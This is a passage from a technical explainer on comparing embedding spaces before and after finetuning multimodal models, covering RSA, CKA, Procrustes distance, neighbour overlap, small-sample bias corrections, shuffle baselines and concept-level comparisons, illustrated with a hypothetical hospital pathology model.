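Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* that the contrastive loss depends only on these products, so rotating the image and text vectors together doesn't change it. They compared models from separate training runs, such as OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP trained on a different dataset. On photographs of pets, the two models' vectors for the same image had an average cosine near zero. After the researchers centred the vectors and applied a single rotation fitted to the images, the cosine rose to about 0.8 or 0.9. The same rotation also brought the two models' text vectors much closer together, although it was fitted without any text.

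A finetuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it probably keeps more of the original orientation than a model trained from scratch. A high average cosine between old and new vectors shows that little moved, but a low one could mean either that the whole space rotated, which is harmless, or that the vectors moved relative to one another.

The rotation is harmless only if it applies to both encoders. If finetuning rotates the image embeddings but not the text embeddings, the similarities among image embeddings stay the same, but they no longer align with the embeddings of their captions.

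### Four scores and what they ignore

Let X be a table in which each row is the base model's vector for one of the n inputs in the comparison set. Let Y be the same table for the finetuned model, with the inputs in the same order.

RSA, or representational similarity analysis, lists the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}=\text{corr}_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_j),\;1-\cos(y_i,y_j)\big)$$

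Suzuki and colleagues use Pearson's correlation, which doesn't change if finetuning adds a constant to all the distances or multiplies them all by the same positive number. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) uses Spearman's, which depends only on the order of the distances. The two correlations can give quite different values for the same models.

Linear CKA, or centered kernel alignment, first subtracts the mean from each column of X and Y. Then

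$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula looks as if it compares coordinates, but Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the numerator equals $\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of inner products. It ignores rotation, uniform scaling and, because of the centring, any vector that finetuning adds to all the inputs.

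Some older scores, based on canonical correlation, also ignore stretching along individual directions. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score shouldn't ignore stretching, because it changes which inputs are close together. They also prove that a score which ignores every invertible linear map is the same for all models when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. With 768 coordinates and 500 slides, such a score would be useless.

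Procrustes distance measures what remains of the difference after the best possible rotation. With X and Y centred and scaled so that $\lVert X\rVert_F=\lVert Y\rVert_F=1$, the squared distance is

$$D^2=\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert X-YR\rVert_F^2=2-2\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The result runs from 0 to 2. To find the rotation itself, *Geometric Stability* (2026) takes the singular value decomposition $Y^{\top}X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and sets $R=UV^{\top}$. This is worth doing even though the distance doesn't require it, because after the rotation one can list the slides that moved furthest. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also describes a version without the scaling, which counts a uniform expansion of the space as a change.

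Neighbour overlap uses the lists $N_k(i)$ of each input's k nearest neighbours:

$$O_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{base}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{finetuned}}(i)|}{k}$$

Each score answers a somewhat different question.

| Score | Question | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Do the models agree on which pairs are close and which are far apart? | Rotation; a constant added to all distances; uniform scaling of distances |
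| Linear CKA | Do the inputs differ from each other in the same main ways? | Rotation; uniform scaling; a common shift; most changes in weak directions |
| Procrustes distance | How much difference is left after the best rotation? | Rotation; uniform scaling; a common shift |
| Neighbour overlap | Does each input keep the same nearest inputs? | Everything outside the neighbour lists, and the order within them |

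Neighbour overlap results can depend on k, the number of neighbours compared. For the chemistry model, the gap between domain and control passages disappeared at k = 50. The choice of k mattered less in other studies, such as *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), which uses the overlap between models to predict how well they will transfer and reached the same conclusions at k = 10, 20, 50 and 100.

The overlap also need not fall steadily as training data are added. *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly Supervising on Molecules* (2026) measured the overlap of the five nearest neighbours between a pretrained molecule model and versions finetuned on different amounts of data. Most of the drop came with the first finetuned version. A large change in neighbours may therefore reflect the start of finetuning more than how much the model has learned.

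### Images alone, texts alone, and images against texts

In a dual encoder, these scores can be computed separately for images and texts. The third comparison is of the similarities between images and texts, and the simplest way to make it is to correlate the entries of the two models' image-by-text similarity matrices.

Pooling all the images and texts into one list before computing RSA is less informative. In both models, an image and a text are usually further apart than two images, because of the modality gap. This difference alone can produce a high correlation even if finetuning has rearranged the images thoroughly.

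The circle example shows why all three comparisons are needed. In it, Finetune 1 learned to tell the classes apart, while Finetune 2 only rotated the texts.

| Compared with the base model | Finetune 1 | Finetune 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, images (Pearson) | 0.83 | 1 |
| Linear CKA, images | 0.91 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, images | 0.09 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, images, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of image-text similarities | 0.52 | 0.97 |

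There are only two texts, so RSA for the texts would use a single distance, which is 10° in both the base model and Finetune 2. The images haven't moved in Finetune 2, so comparing images alone or texts alone shows no change, although the texts are now much closer to the images. The image-text correlation does fall slightly.

Finetune 1 is the better model, but it has lower scores on every measure except neighbour overlap because classifying the B images correctly required changing the space. A high score on domain inputs therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

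A second way to compare images with texts works within one model. One puts the image vectors in X and the vectors of their captions in Y, computes CKA or neighbour overlap between the two, and repeats this for the finetuned model. The score shows whether images that are close together have captions that are close together. This method doesn't require a shared space, so it also works for the hidden states of a multimodal language model. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that an image lies near its own caption, because rotating all the image vectors and leaving the caption vectors in place wouldn't change the score.

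### When the scores disagree

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose 90% of the variation among a set of slides lies along one direction, such as the strength of the stain, and 10% along another that separates two diagnoses. Suppose also that finetuning leaves the first direction unchanged and replaces the second with an unrelated feature. CKA is then 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.99, even though the model has lost the distinction between the diagnoses. The squared Procrustes distance shows the change more clearly, at 0.2 out of a possible 2.

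*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that this is a problem in practice. It tested whether similarity scores change when important directions are deleted, stay about the same when only the random seed differs, and track accuracy on unfamiliar data. Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CKA often did poorly. The study suggests that CKA may have failed to track accuracy on unfamiliar data because it responds weakly to moderate differences.

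*Back into Plato's Cave* compared a vision model with 12 language models on ImageNet images and their captions, and CKA and RSA gave very different results. The two kinds of model were 83% to 92% as similar as vision models are to each other by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as similar by RSA. The researchers conclude that CKA mainly reflects coarse structure that images and texts share, while RSA also depends on the finer ordering of the distances. It would therefore be misleading to summarize either result as "the models are 90% aligned."

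CKA can be perfect for finetuned CLIP models even when there are visible changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model's image vectors and counted how many of the autoencoder's features stayed active after finetuning.

| Model in Morelli and colleagues' runs | CKA with the base model | Features kept |
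|---|---|---|
| Standard finetuning | 0.40 | 19% |
| Weights averaged with the base model's | 0.83 | 43% |
| Penalty on the distance each vector moves | 1.00 | 67% |

The last model has the same geometry as the base model as far as CKA can detect, but a third of the features differ. The share of concepts that changed may be smaller, because the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each image, and a tiny movement can replace one feature with another of nearly equal strength. A rotation would also reduce the number of shared features without affecting CKA. This could partly explain the low number for standard finetuning, although its CKA of 0.40 shows that the space did much more than rotate.

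Emphasising the strong directions is sometimes right. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, finetuned BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation between its scores and human ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.84. Removing the 12 strongest directions raised the base model's correlation to 0.69 but lowered the finetuned model's to 0.82. Removing the 700 weakest of the 768 directions left the finetuned model's correlation at 0.83.

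So after finetuning, a few strong directions were nearly enough for the task, whereas in the base model the strongest ones had hurt performance. A low CKA between two such models would reflect a useful change. Rajaee and Pilehvar also checked whether performance improved because the vectors were spread more evenly. This was apparently not the reason, because the finetuned space was still very uneven, and removing directions to make it more even lowered performance.

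### Preserved geometry and retained ability in CLIP

The study by Suzuki and colleagues makes it possible to compare RSA with accuracy across several finetuned versions of one CLIP model. Their method, Difference Vector Equalization (DiVE), tries to preserve the arrangement of the embeddings during finetuning. For each image $x_i$ in a reference set of captioned pictures, it computes how far the vector has moved:

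$$u_i=f_{\text{finetuned}}(x_i)-f_{\text{base}}(x_i)$$

The same calculation for the caption gives $v_i$. Training then adds two penalties to the contrastive loss. The first, $\lVert u_i-m\rVert^2+\lVert v_i-m\rVert^2$, keeps every movement close to a running average $m$. The second, $\lVert u_i-v_i\rVert^2$, keeps each image moving with its own caption. The points can move without penalty if they all move together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged.

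The other methods in the comparison are FLYP, which finetunes both encoders with the ordinary contrastive loss, and SnD, which is meant to keep the reference images from moving at all. The replay version of FLYP continues to train on the reference images and captions. The researchers finetuned all the models to classify ImageNet images. They computed RSA between each finetuned model and the base model on Flickr8K, a separate collection of captioned photographs. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, on five shifted versions of it, and on ten other classification datasets without further training.

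| Model | RSA with the base model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base CLIP | 1 | 68.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| FLYP | 0.825 | 82.2% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| SnD | 0.847 | 82.4% | 60.7% | 54.4% |
| FLYP with replay | 0.850 | 82.1% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| DiVE, constraining cosines instead | 0.949 | 82.4% | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| DiVE, second penalty only | 0.976 | 82.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
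| DiVE, first penalty only | 0.978 | 82.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| DiVE | 0.981 | 82.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

Ranking the seven finetuned models by RSA gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the shifted test sets or on the ten other datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, the task they were trained on, hardly varies. RSA therefore tracked how much general ability each model had retained, but was almost no help in judging how well it had learned ImageNet.

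The base model is an even clearer example. Its RSA with itself is 1, and it does best on the ten other datasets, but it is about 14 points worse on ImageNet than any of the finetuned models. It also has the lowest accuracy in the table on the shifted test sets, where accuracy depends on both learning ImageNet's categories and retaining what the model learned before finetuning.

The results don't establish that preserving the geometry caused the better accuracy. There are only seven finetuned models, and four of them are variants of DiVE. The methods also differ in ways other than their effect on RSA. For example, DiVE discourages rotations, which RSA can't detect. SnD and FLYP with replay have practically the same RSA, but their accuracy on the other datasets differs by 3.7 points, so accuracy must also depend on something else.

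The results also depend on the reference data. With 8,000 reference pictures, DiVE reached 55.2% on the ten other datasets, compared with 63.7% when it used three million. Plain FLYP used no reference pictures, but SnD and the replay version used the same three million as DiVE, so the extra data can't explain DiVE's advantage over those two. But DiVE's penalties directly limit how far the embeddings of captioned photographs move, so a high RSA on another set of captioned photographs may mostly confirm that the penalties worked.

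A better test of the cause would vary the strength of one constraint and keep everything else the same. Suzuki and colleagues mention that strengthening SnD's constraint raised both RSA and accuracy on the other datasets but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. This makes a link between preserved geometry and retained ability more plausible, but it also shows that a model can have a high RSA because it failed to learn the finetuning task.

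DiVE again had the highest accuracy of the finetuned models on familiar data, shifted data and the ten other datasets when the training used wildlife photographs or satellite images. But the RSA figures cover only ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the same RSA ordering holds in narrower domains.

For the hospital's model, RSA would be most useful on everyday photographs, where a low value warns that finetuning may have harmed the model's general ability. Some drop is expected on the slides if the base model arranged them badly.

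### Changes from layer to layer

In *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) computed these scores at every layer of a multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL, in two sizes, before and after contrastive training on pairs of sentences. They trained only the language model, using LoRA, and froze the image encoder and the connector. At each layer they measured the overlap between an image's nearest neighbours among the images and its caption's nearest neighbours among the captions.

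The overlap rose after training, although the training data contained no images. The larger model had a higher overlap than the smaller one before and after training. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the same kind of training also spread out the embeddings of images, audio and video. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models had already aligned images with text during their original training and that the contrastive step made this alignment easier to use.

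That explanation is reasonable because image and text vectors pass through the same language model, so the new weights affect both. It also means a rise in image-text alignment after finetuning on captioned slides could come largely from the captions. Finetuning a control model on the captions alone would show how much of the rise requires the slides.

*Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (İnce, Martins and colleagues, 2025) tracked alignment across stages of training rather than across layers. The researchers connected encoders for satellite images, pictures of galaxies, motion-sensor readings and molecules to a language model. Linear CKA between the encoders' outputs and the matching texts was fairly high. It dropped when a connector trained on other kinds of input mapped these outputs into the language model's input space, then partly recovered as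 the researchers adapted the connector and finetuned it. The recovery was clearest for galaxies and smaller for molecules.

The value was high at the start because the encoders' outputs were already arranged much like the texts, but the language model couldn't make good use of them until the connector had adapted. A high CKA therefore doesn't mean that the language model can use the outputs well. CKA also tends to come out too high when the sample is small relative to the number of coordinates. Here each encoder output has between 512 and 1,024 coordinates, and the samples contain 2,048 molecules but only 128 inputs of each other kind. The order of the stages is therefore more informative than the exact values, and the molecules are hard to compare with the other inputs.

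In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared two robot-control models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, with the vision-language models they came from. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the image positions, over the text positions and over both, and computed CKA between training stages. They then averaged the CKA scores over layers. The text vectors changed most in π0.5, but in OpenVLA they stayed much the same and the image vectors changed more.

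Shi and colleagues then blocked the models' access to text while they generated actions. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 96% of attempts on three of the four task sets, but its success rate on the fourth fell from 93.5% to 39%. OpenVLA failed every attempt. So the model whose text vectors had changed most depended less on direct access to the text. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports CKA at text positions on the grounds that it "directly reflects" how much language understanding survives. The comparison of π0.5 and OpenVLA is a reason to test that understanding separately.

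The layer that changes most may also reflect a new output format more than the subject of the finetuning. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared OpenVLA with versions that output continuous movements instead of discrete action tokens, and found the main differences in the last third of the layers. Versions finetuned on different sets of tasks differed much less from each other, with cosines of at least 0.973 between their average hidden states in the last layer. Because these cosines compare averages, they could miss a rearrangement of individual images around the same average. For a pathology model that also learns a new answer format, a control model finetuned to give everyday answers in that format would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of learning pathology.

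## Checking that a similarity score is not a statistical artefact

Two unrelated sets of random vectors can have a CKA close to 1. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a CKA of 0.976 for two such sets, each containing 200 vectors with 8,192 coordinates. If a hospital compares its base and finetuned models on a few hundred slides, a high CKA may come largely from the small sample.

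### Why CKA is too high on small samples

CKA compares two tables of inner products, and the diagonal of each table holds the product of every input with itself. If all d coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the diagonal entries are about d and the other entries vary around 0 with variance d.

The numerator of CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The n diagonal products contribute about d² each, even if the models are unrelated, while the other products cancel out on average. In the denominator, the squared entries of each table add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere. So for unrelated data

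$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 512 coordinates, this gives 0.51 for 500 inputs, 0.20 for 2,000 and 0.05 for 10,000. It gives 0.976 for Tang and colleagues' random vectors, which is the value they measured.

Real embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, which makes the bias smaller. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the same calculation works with d replaced by the effective dimension:

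$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

An embedding with 512 coordinates but an effective dimension of 20 has a bias of only 0.04 at 500 inputs.

The bias also affects models that are related. If c is the CKA that an unlimited sample would give, the measured CKA for evenly spread data is about (d + nc)/(d + n). Suppose c is 0.5 for both slides and everyday photographs, and d is 512. With 500 slides and 10,000 photographs, the measured values are 0.75 and 0.52, so finetuning seems to have changed the photographs much more than the slides. Small samples also hide differences between finetuned models. With 500 inputs, two models with true values of 0.5 and 0.9 have measured values of 0.75 and 0.95, so both look closer to the base model than they are.

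The usual correction leaves out the diagonals. Let K and L be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of ones. Debiased CKA uses the quantity

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(KL)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^{\top}KL\mathbf 1\right]$$

and divides H(K, L) by the square root of H(K, K)H(L, L). The second and third terms replace the centring step of ordinary CKA. In Tang and colleagues' example, the correction lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001. Debiased CKA can be slightly negative when two models are unrelated. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a similar check on 25,000 inputs with 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. After the researchers shuffled the pairing of inputs, debiased CKA was at most 0.00054.

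This correction accounts for a limited number of inputs but not for missing coordinates. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the corrected score is too low when researchers record only a sample of each model's coordinates. This is common in neuroscience, but it could also affect an evaluator who stored only the first 64 coordinates of each vector to save space.

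RSA only uses pairs of different inputs, so its average is zero when inputs are matched at random between the two embedding spaces. Procrustes distance has a problem like CKA's, because a rotation can bring even unrelated sets of evenly spread vectors close together when there are far more coordinates than inputs.

### Comparing the score with shuffled inputs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a correction that works for any similarity score. The correction first computes the score s on the real data. It then shuffles the finetuned model's vectors, so that each slide's base vector is paired with a random slide's finetuned vector, and computes the score again. Repeating the shuffle and rescoring 200 times shows which scores can arise when the pairing carries no information.

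The next step is to sort all 201 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. For a 5% significance level, the 191st score is the threshold τ. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

The calibrated score is 0 for anything below the threshold and still 1 for perfect agreement. In the example with 500 slides, the measured CKA was 0.75 and shuffling gave about 0.51, so the calibrated score was about 0.5, the true value. The p-value is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the real one, so it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

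Shuffling can also correct for picking the best layers after seeing the results. If researchers report the highest score among all 576 pairs of layers in two 24-layer models, they can apply the same shuffle to all the layers, record the highest of the 576 shuffled scores, and repeat. They can then compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum is not enough, because in simulations with unrelated data that maximum still rose with the number of layers.

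The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is not true of ten tiles from the same patient. For grouped data, the researchers recommend shuffling only within groups or shuffling whole groups. If slides are shuffled only within each hospital, for example, the shuffled scores still include any agreement that comes from differences between hospitals, so a higher real score shows that the models agree about something beyond those differences.

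For neighbour overlap, no shuffling is needed to find the average chance level. If two lists of k neighbours are random selections from the other n − 1 inputs, they share k²/(n − 1) inputs on average, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With ten neighbours and 500 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is 2%, regardless of how many coordinates the vectors have. For the 800 chemistry passages, it is 1.3% at ten neighbours and 6.3% at fifty, far below the measured overlaps of 35% to 44%.

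After calibration, the conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of score. The researchers re-examined the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable, using 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. For Procrustes similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. So calibration removed most of the evidence that the distances between inputs become more alike as models become more capable, but not the evidence that the models increasingly have the same inputs as neighbours.

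### Reference values for models with a shared origin

Shuffling is less informative in a before-and-after comparison. The finetuned model started from the base model's weights, so their similarity will almost always be higher than chance, whatever the training did. A score at chance level more likely means that the two sets of vectors are in different orders. It is more useful to test whether training on the domain changed the space more than other training would have.

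Tang and colleagues' language-model results show how little a high score can mean. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models, 14 models in all, using the hidden states at layer 18 for 200 questions. Debiased CKA averaged 0.801 for the two versions of the same model and 0.646 for unrelated models. The two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b had a score of 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version but 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7b, which the researchers count as unrelated. (Both models come from the same company, so their training data may have been similar.)

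In another test, Tang and colleagues compared only the seven base models and found an average similarity score of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average was still 0.46. Even an untrained network may preserve some of the similarities among its inputs, such as shared words.

In these language models, a debiased CKA of 0.8 after finetuning was only about 0.15 above the average for unrelated models, so it may not indicate strong preservation. These numbers come from one layer and one set of questions, so they are not reference values for a pathology model.

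A similarity score is easier to interpret alongside the score of a control model. Suppose the pathology model has a debiased CKA of 0.72 with the base model on held-out slides, and a control model finetuned on street photographs has 0.74 on the same slides. Most of the drop from 1 can then be explained without the pathology data. If the control model has 0.95 instead, the pathology data probably made a real difference.

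It also helps to compare two pathology models trained with different seeds. Suppose each has a squared Procrustes distance of 0.30 from the base model. If training had moved the slide embeddings in unrelated directions in the two models, the squared distance between them would be about 0.60, because the squares of perpendicular movements add up. If it is only 0.10, chance accounts for roughly 0.05 of each model's 0.30, and the two models share the other 0.25. These figures are approximate because Procrustes distance fits a new rotation for each comparison. The control model is still needed to measure how much of the shared movement any finetuning would cause.

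### When CKA and behaviour come apart

CKA can fall sharply even if the model works as well as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some inputs stay in place and all the others move together in one direction. They proved that as the distance grows, the linear CKA between the old and new vectors approaches

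$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their average vector, and x stands for the centred original vectors.

For example, suppose half the slides show tumours and, before finetuning, the difference between tumours and healthy tissue accounts for 10% of the variation and the effective dimension is 25. If finetuning moves the tumours far from the healthy tissue without changing the distances within each group, CKA approaches 1 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, even though the groups are now easier to tell apart. The hospital would be pleased with this change, but someone who saw only the CKA score might think finetuning had damaged the model.

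The formula also shows how a single outlier can bring CKA close to zero, even when the two sets of vectors are identical for thousands of other inputs. The outlier only has to be far enough from the other vectors. This is a greater risk for the hidden states of a multimodal language model than for the final embeddings of a dual encoder, which are usually scaled to length 1 and so can't be more than 2 apart.

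Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a network trained to classify small photographs into ten categories. They moved some of the network's vectors without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA fell to about zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both the old and the new vectors with over 90% accuracy.

They also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA between layers, including one shaped like a Christmas tree. Accuracy was 85.9% for the original network and at least 85.3% for those with picture-shaped patterns. The researchers manipulated CKA deliberately, and they say that such changes don't necessarily occur in many applications. But in one of the networks, they found that training had moved part of one category far from the rest, much as in their theorem.

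A similarity score can also show only a small change when the effect on the network is severe. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) examined networks that assign a category to every pixel of an image, before and after they learned new categories. With two training methods designed to limit forgetting, CKA showed only small changes in the later layers, but a test of functional similarity between the old and new networks showed that these changes had severe effects.

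*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* measured how much information a model can lose before a similarity score detects the loss. The researchers deleted the weakest directions from BERT's last layer until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained with different seeds. CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a classifier that used the vectors to tell positive film reviews from negative ones had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance reached the threshold after about 85% of the directions were deleted, when accuracy was 70%.

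### Which measure to use

The same study tested whether similarity scores can predict differences in behaviour. For each group of models, the researchers took the most accurate one as a reference. They then used a rank correlation to measure how well the other models' distances from the reference matched the gaps in accuracy.

| What differed between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
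| Finetuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Training seed, image models | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The first row covers 100 copies of BERT finetuned on the same data. Their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, and both scores partly tracked this variation, although they were computed on ordinary sentences. In the last two rows, the scores barely tracked accuracy, possibly because it varied less between the models.

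*ReSi* compared 24 similarity measures in six tests, such as whether a measure can separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models of graphs (networks of linked items). Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision models. It is closely related to neighbour overlap and applies the Jaccard index to neighbour lists. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half.

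One test is especially relevant to scanner effects. The researchers added artificial clues to the training data that gave away the label with varying reliability, then checked whether each measure could distinguish the resulting models. For one image network, CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity all distinguished them perfectly. For BERT, Jaccard similarity scored 0.64 out of 1 and CKA only 0.38. A similarity score could therefore fail to show that a finetuned model has started to rely on the scanner. Even if the score does reveal a change, it doesn't show that the scanner caused it.

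Each model in *ReSi* processes only one kind of input, so the rankings may differ for joint embedding spaces. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also found no measure that consistently tracked behaviour best.

How closely embedding similarity tracks accuracy also depends on the subject of the images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. On photographs of a single kind of subject, such as cars or flowers, models with less similar embeddings also tended to differ more in accuracy. On specialised images, including lymph node tissue and satellite pictures, this correlation was consistently low. A difference in CKA on pathology slides may therefore be a very poor guide to which model is more accurate.

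### How many inputs are enough

Ciernik and colleagues also measured CKA on subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 40 images from each of its 1,000 categories. Linear CKA was stable from about 10,000 images. A version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000, and even then it varied slightly more between random subsets.

Few hospitals have 10,000 slides from different patients. A smaller set may be enough if it is less varied than ImageNet and the score is debiased, but this needs checking. One can compute the score on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 slides and see whether it levels off. As the sample grows, a debiased score should fluctuate less and should not steadily rise or fall.

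Resampling the slides shows how uncertain the score is, but drawing them with replacement distorts debiased CKA, as it does the silhouette. A resample of n inputs contains roughly n pairs of identical copies, counting each pair in both orders. The inner product of two copies is as large as a diagonal entry, so nearly all the bias that debiasing removed returns. Copies also raise neighbour overlap, because an input's copy is its nearest neighbour in both models.

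Drawing a random half of the patients without replacement avoids this problem. The standard deviation of the scores across 500 such draws is a good estimate of the uncertainty in the full-sample score, because a half-sample score varies around the full-sample score about as much as the full-sample score varies around the true value. Using the same halves for the finetuned model and the control model gives the uncertainty of the difference between their scores.

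### A procedure for the finetuned model

The hospital could start with equal numbers of slides and everyday photographs, using one slide per patient. Equal numbers matter for neighbour overlap too, because a larger set has more candidates for the same number of places in each neighbour list. Shuffling the slides once should bring debiased CKA to about zero and neighbour overlap to about k/(n − 1). If it doesn't, the code probably has an error.

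The next step is to compute two measures of different kinds, such as debiased CKA and neighbour overlap, between the base model and every finetuned model. Resampling the slides estimates the uncertainty from the choice of slides, and training with several seeds estimates the uncertainty from training. Neither can replace the other, because even 10,000 slides from a single training run can't show how much the scores would change in another run.

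Suppose the results on 2,000 slides, with three seeds for each kind of training, are as follows.

| Compared with the base model | Debiased CKA | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on pathology | 0.71 to 0.75 | 31% to 34% |
| Finetuned on street photographs | 0.72 to 0.76 | 52% to 55% |

Finetuning on pathology changed the space about as much as finetuning the control models on street photographs, as measured by CKA, but it changed the slides' nearest neighbours much more. In all three pathology models, slides kept fewer of their original neighbours than in any of the three control models. If the training data made no difference, this would happen only one time in 20. The pathology data therefore probably rearranged similar slides without much further effect on the broad layout. The scores don't measure whether the new neighbours are better, so a pathologist would need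 to look at them.

If CKA had fallen much further for the pathology models than for the controls, but neighbour overlap had been the same for both, it would be more likely that whole groups of slides had moved apart. The hospital could check this by measuring the distances between the average vectors of the diagnoses. It could also recalculate CKA without the most distant slides to see whether a few outliers caused the drop.

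## Identifying which concepts changed

If debiased CKA between the base model and the pathology model is 0.72, the hospital still doesn't know whether finetuning changed how the model represents tumour grade, inflammation or only the colour of the stain. To find out, researchers break the vectors down into concepts, which are points or directions in the space that each stand for a pattern a person could recognise. A list of these concepts is called a concept dictionary. Researchers then match the base model's dictionary with the finetuned model's and look at which concepts moved, appeared or disappeared.

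### Building concepts for one word

To find concepts, Khayatan and colleagues collected LLaVA's hidden states for one word, such as "bus", in its captions. They used k-means to group these vectors, one per image, into 20 clusters and treated each cluster centre as a concept.

Each concept gets two labels. One is the set of images that activate it most. The other comes from the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix by a concept vector u gives scores for the concept, and the highest-scoring words form a list T(u). The text grounding overlap compares the lists of two concepts:

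$$\text{T-Overlap}(u,u')=100\times\frac{|T(u)\cap T(u')|}{|T(u)|}$$

The researchers finetuned LLaVA with LoRA on three sets of image descriptions selected by keyword: about 27,000 that mention places, 21,000 that mention colours and 5,000 that mention sentiments. They passed the same captioned photographs through the base model and each finetuned model, built concepts for each model, and matched each base model concept with the finetuned model concept that had the highest cosine similarity to it.

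Some concepts were refined. For example, in the places finetune, a concept with the words "photograph", "slice", "plate" and "hand" matched one with "plate", "table", "piece" and "restaurant". They share only one of these four words (25% overlap), although both are clearly about food on a plate. Other concepts changed completely and shared almost no words with their nearest match. Several base concepts could also match the same finetuned concept.

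Khayatan and colleagues tracked the concepts throughout finetuning in a smaller model that they trained for longer. The concepts steadily became less similar to the originals, but at different rates. Among the concepts for "dog", the two that were actually about hot dogs changed less than most.

Like any comparison of clusters, the overlap needs a baseline from repeated runs on the base model. If two such runs typically share 60% of the words, an overlap of 55% after finetuning is not enough to conclude that finetuning replaced a concept.

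### Concept shift vectors

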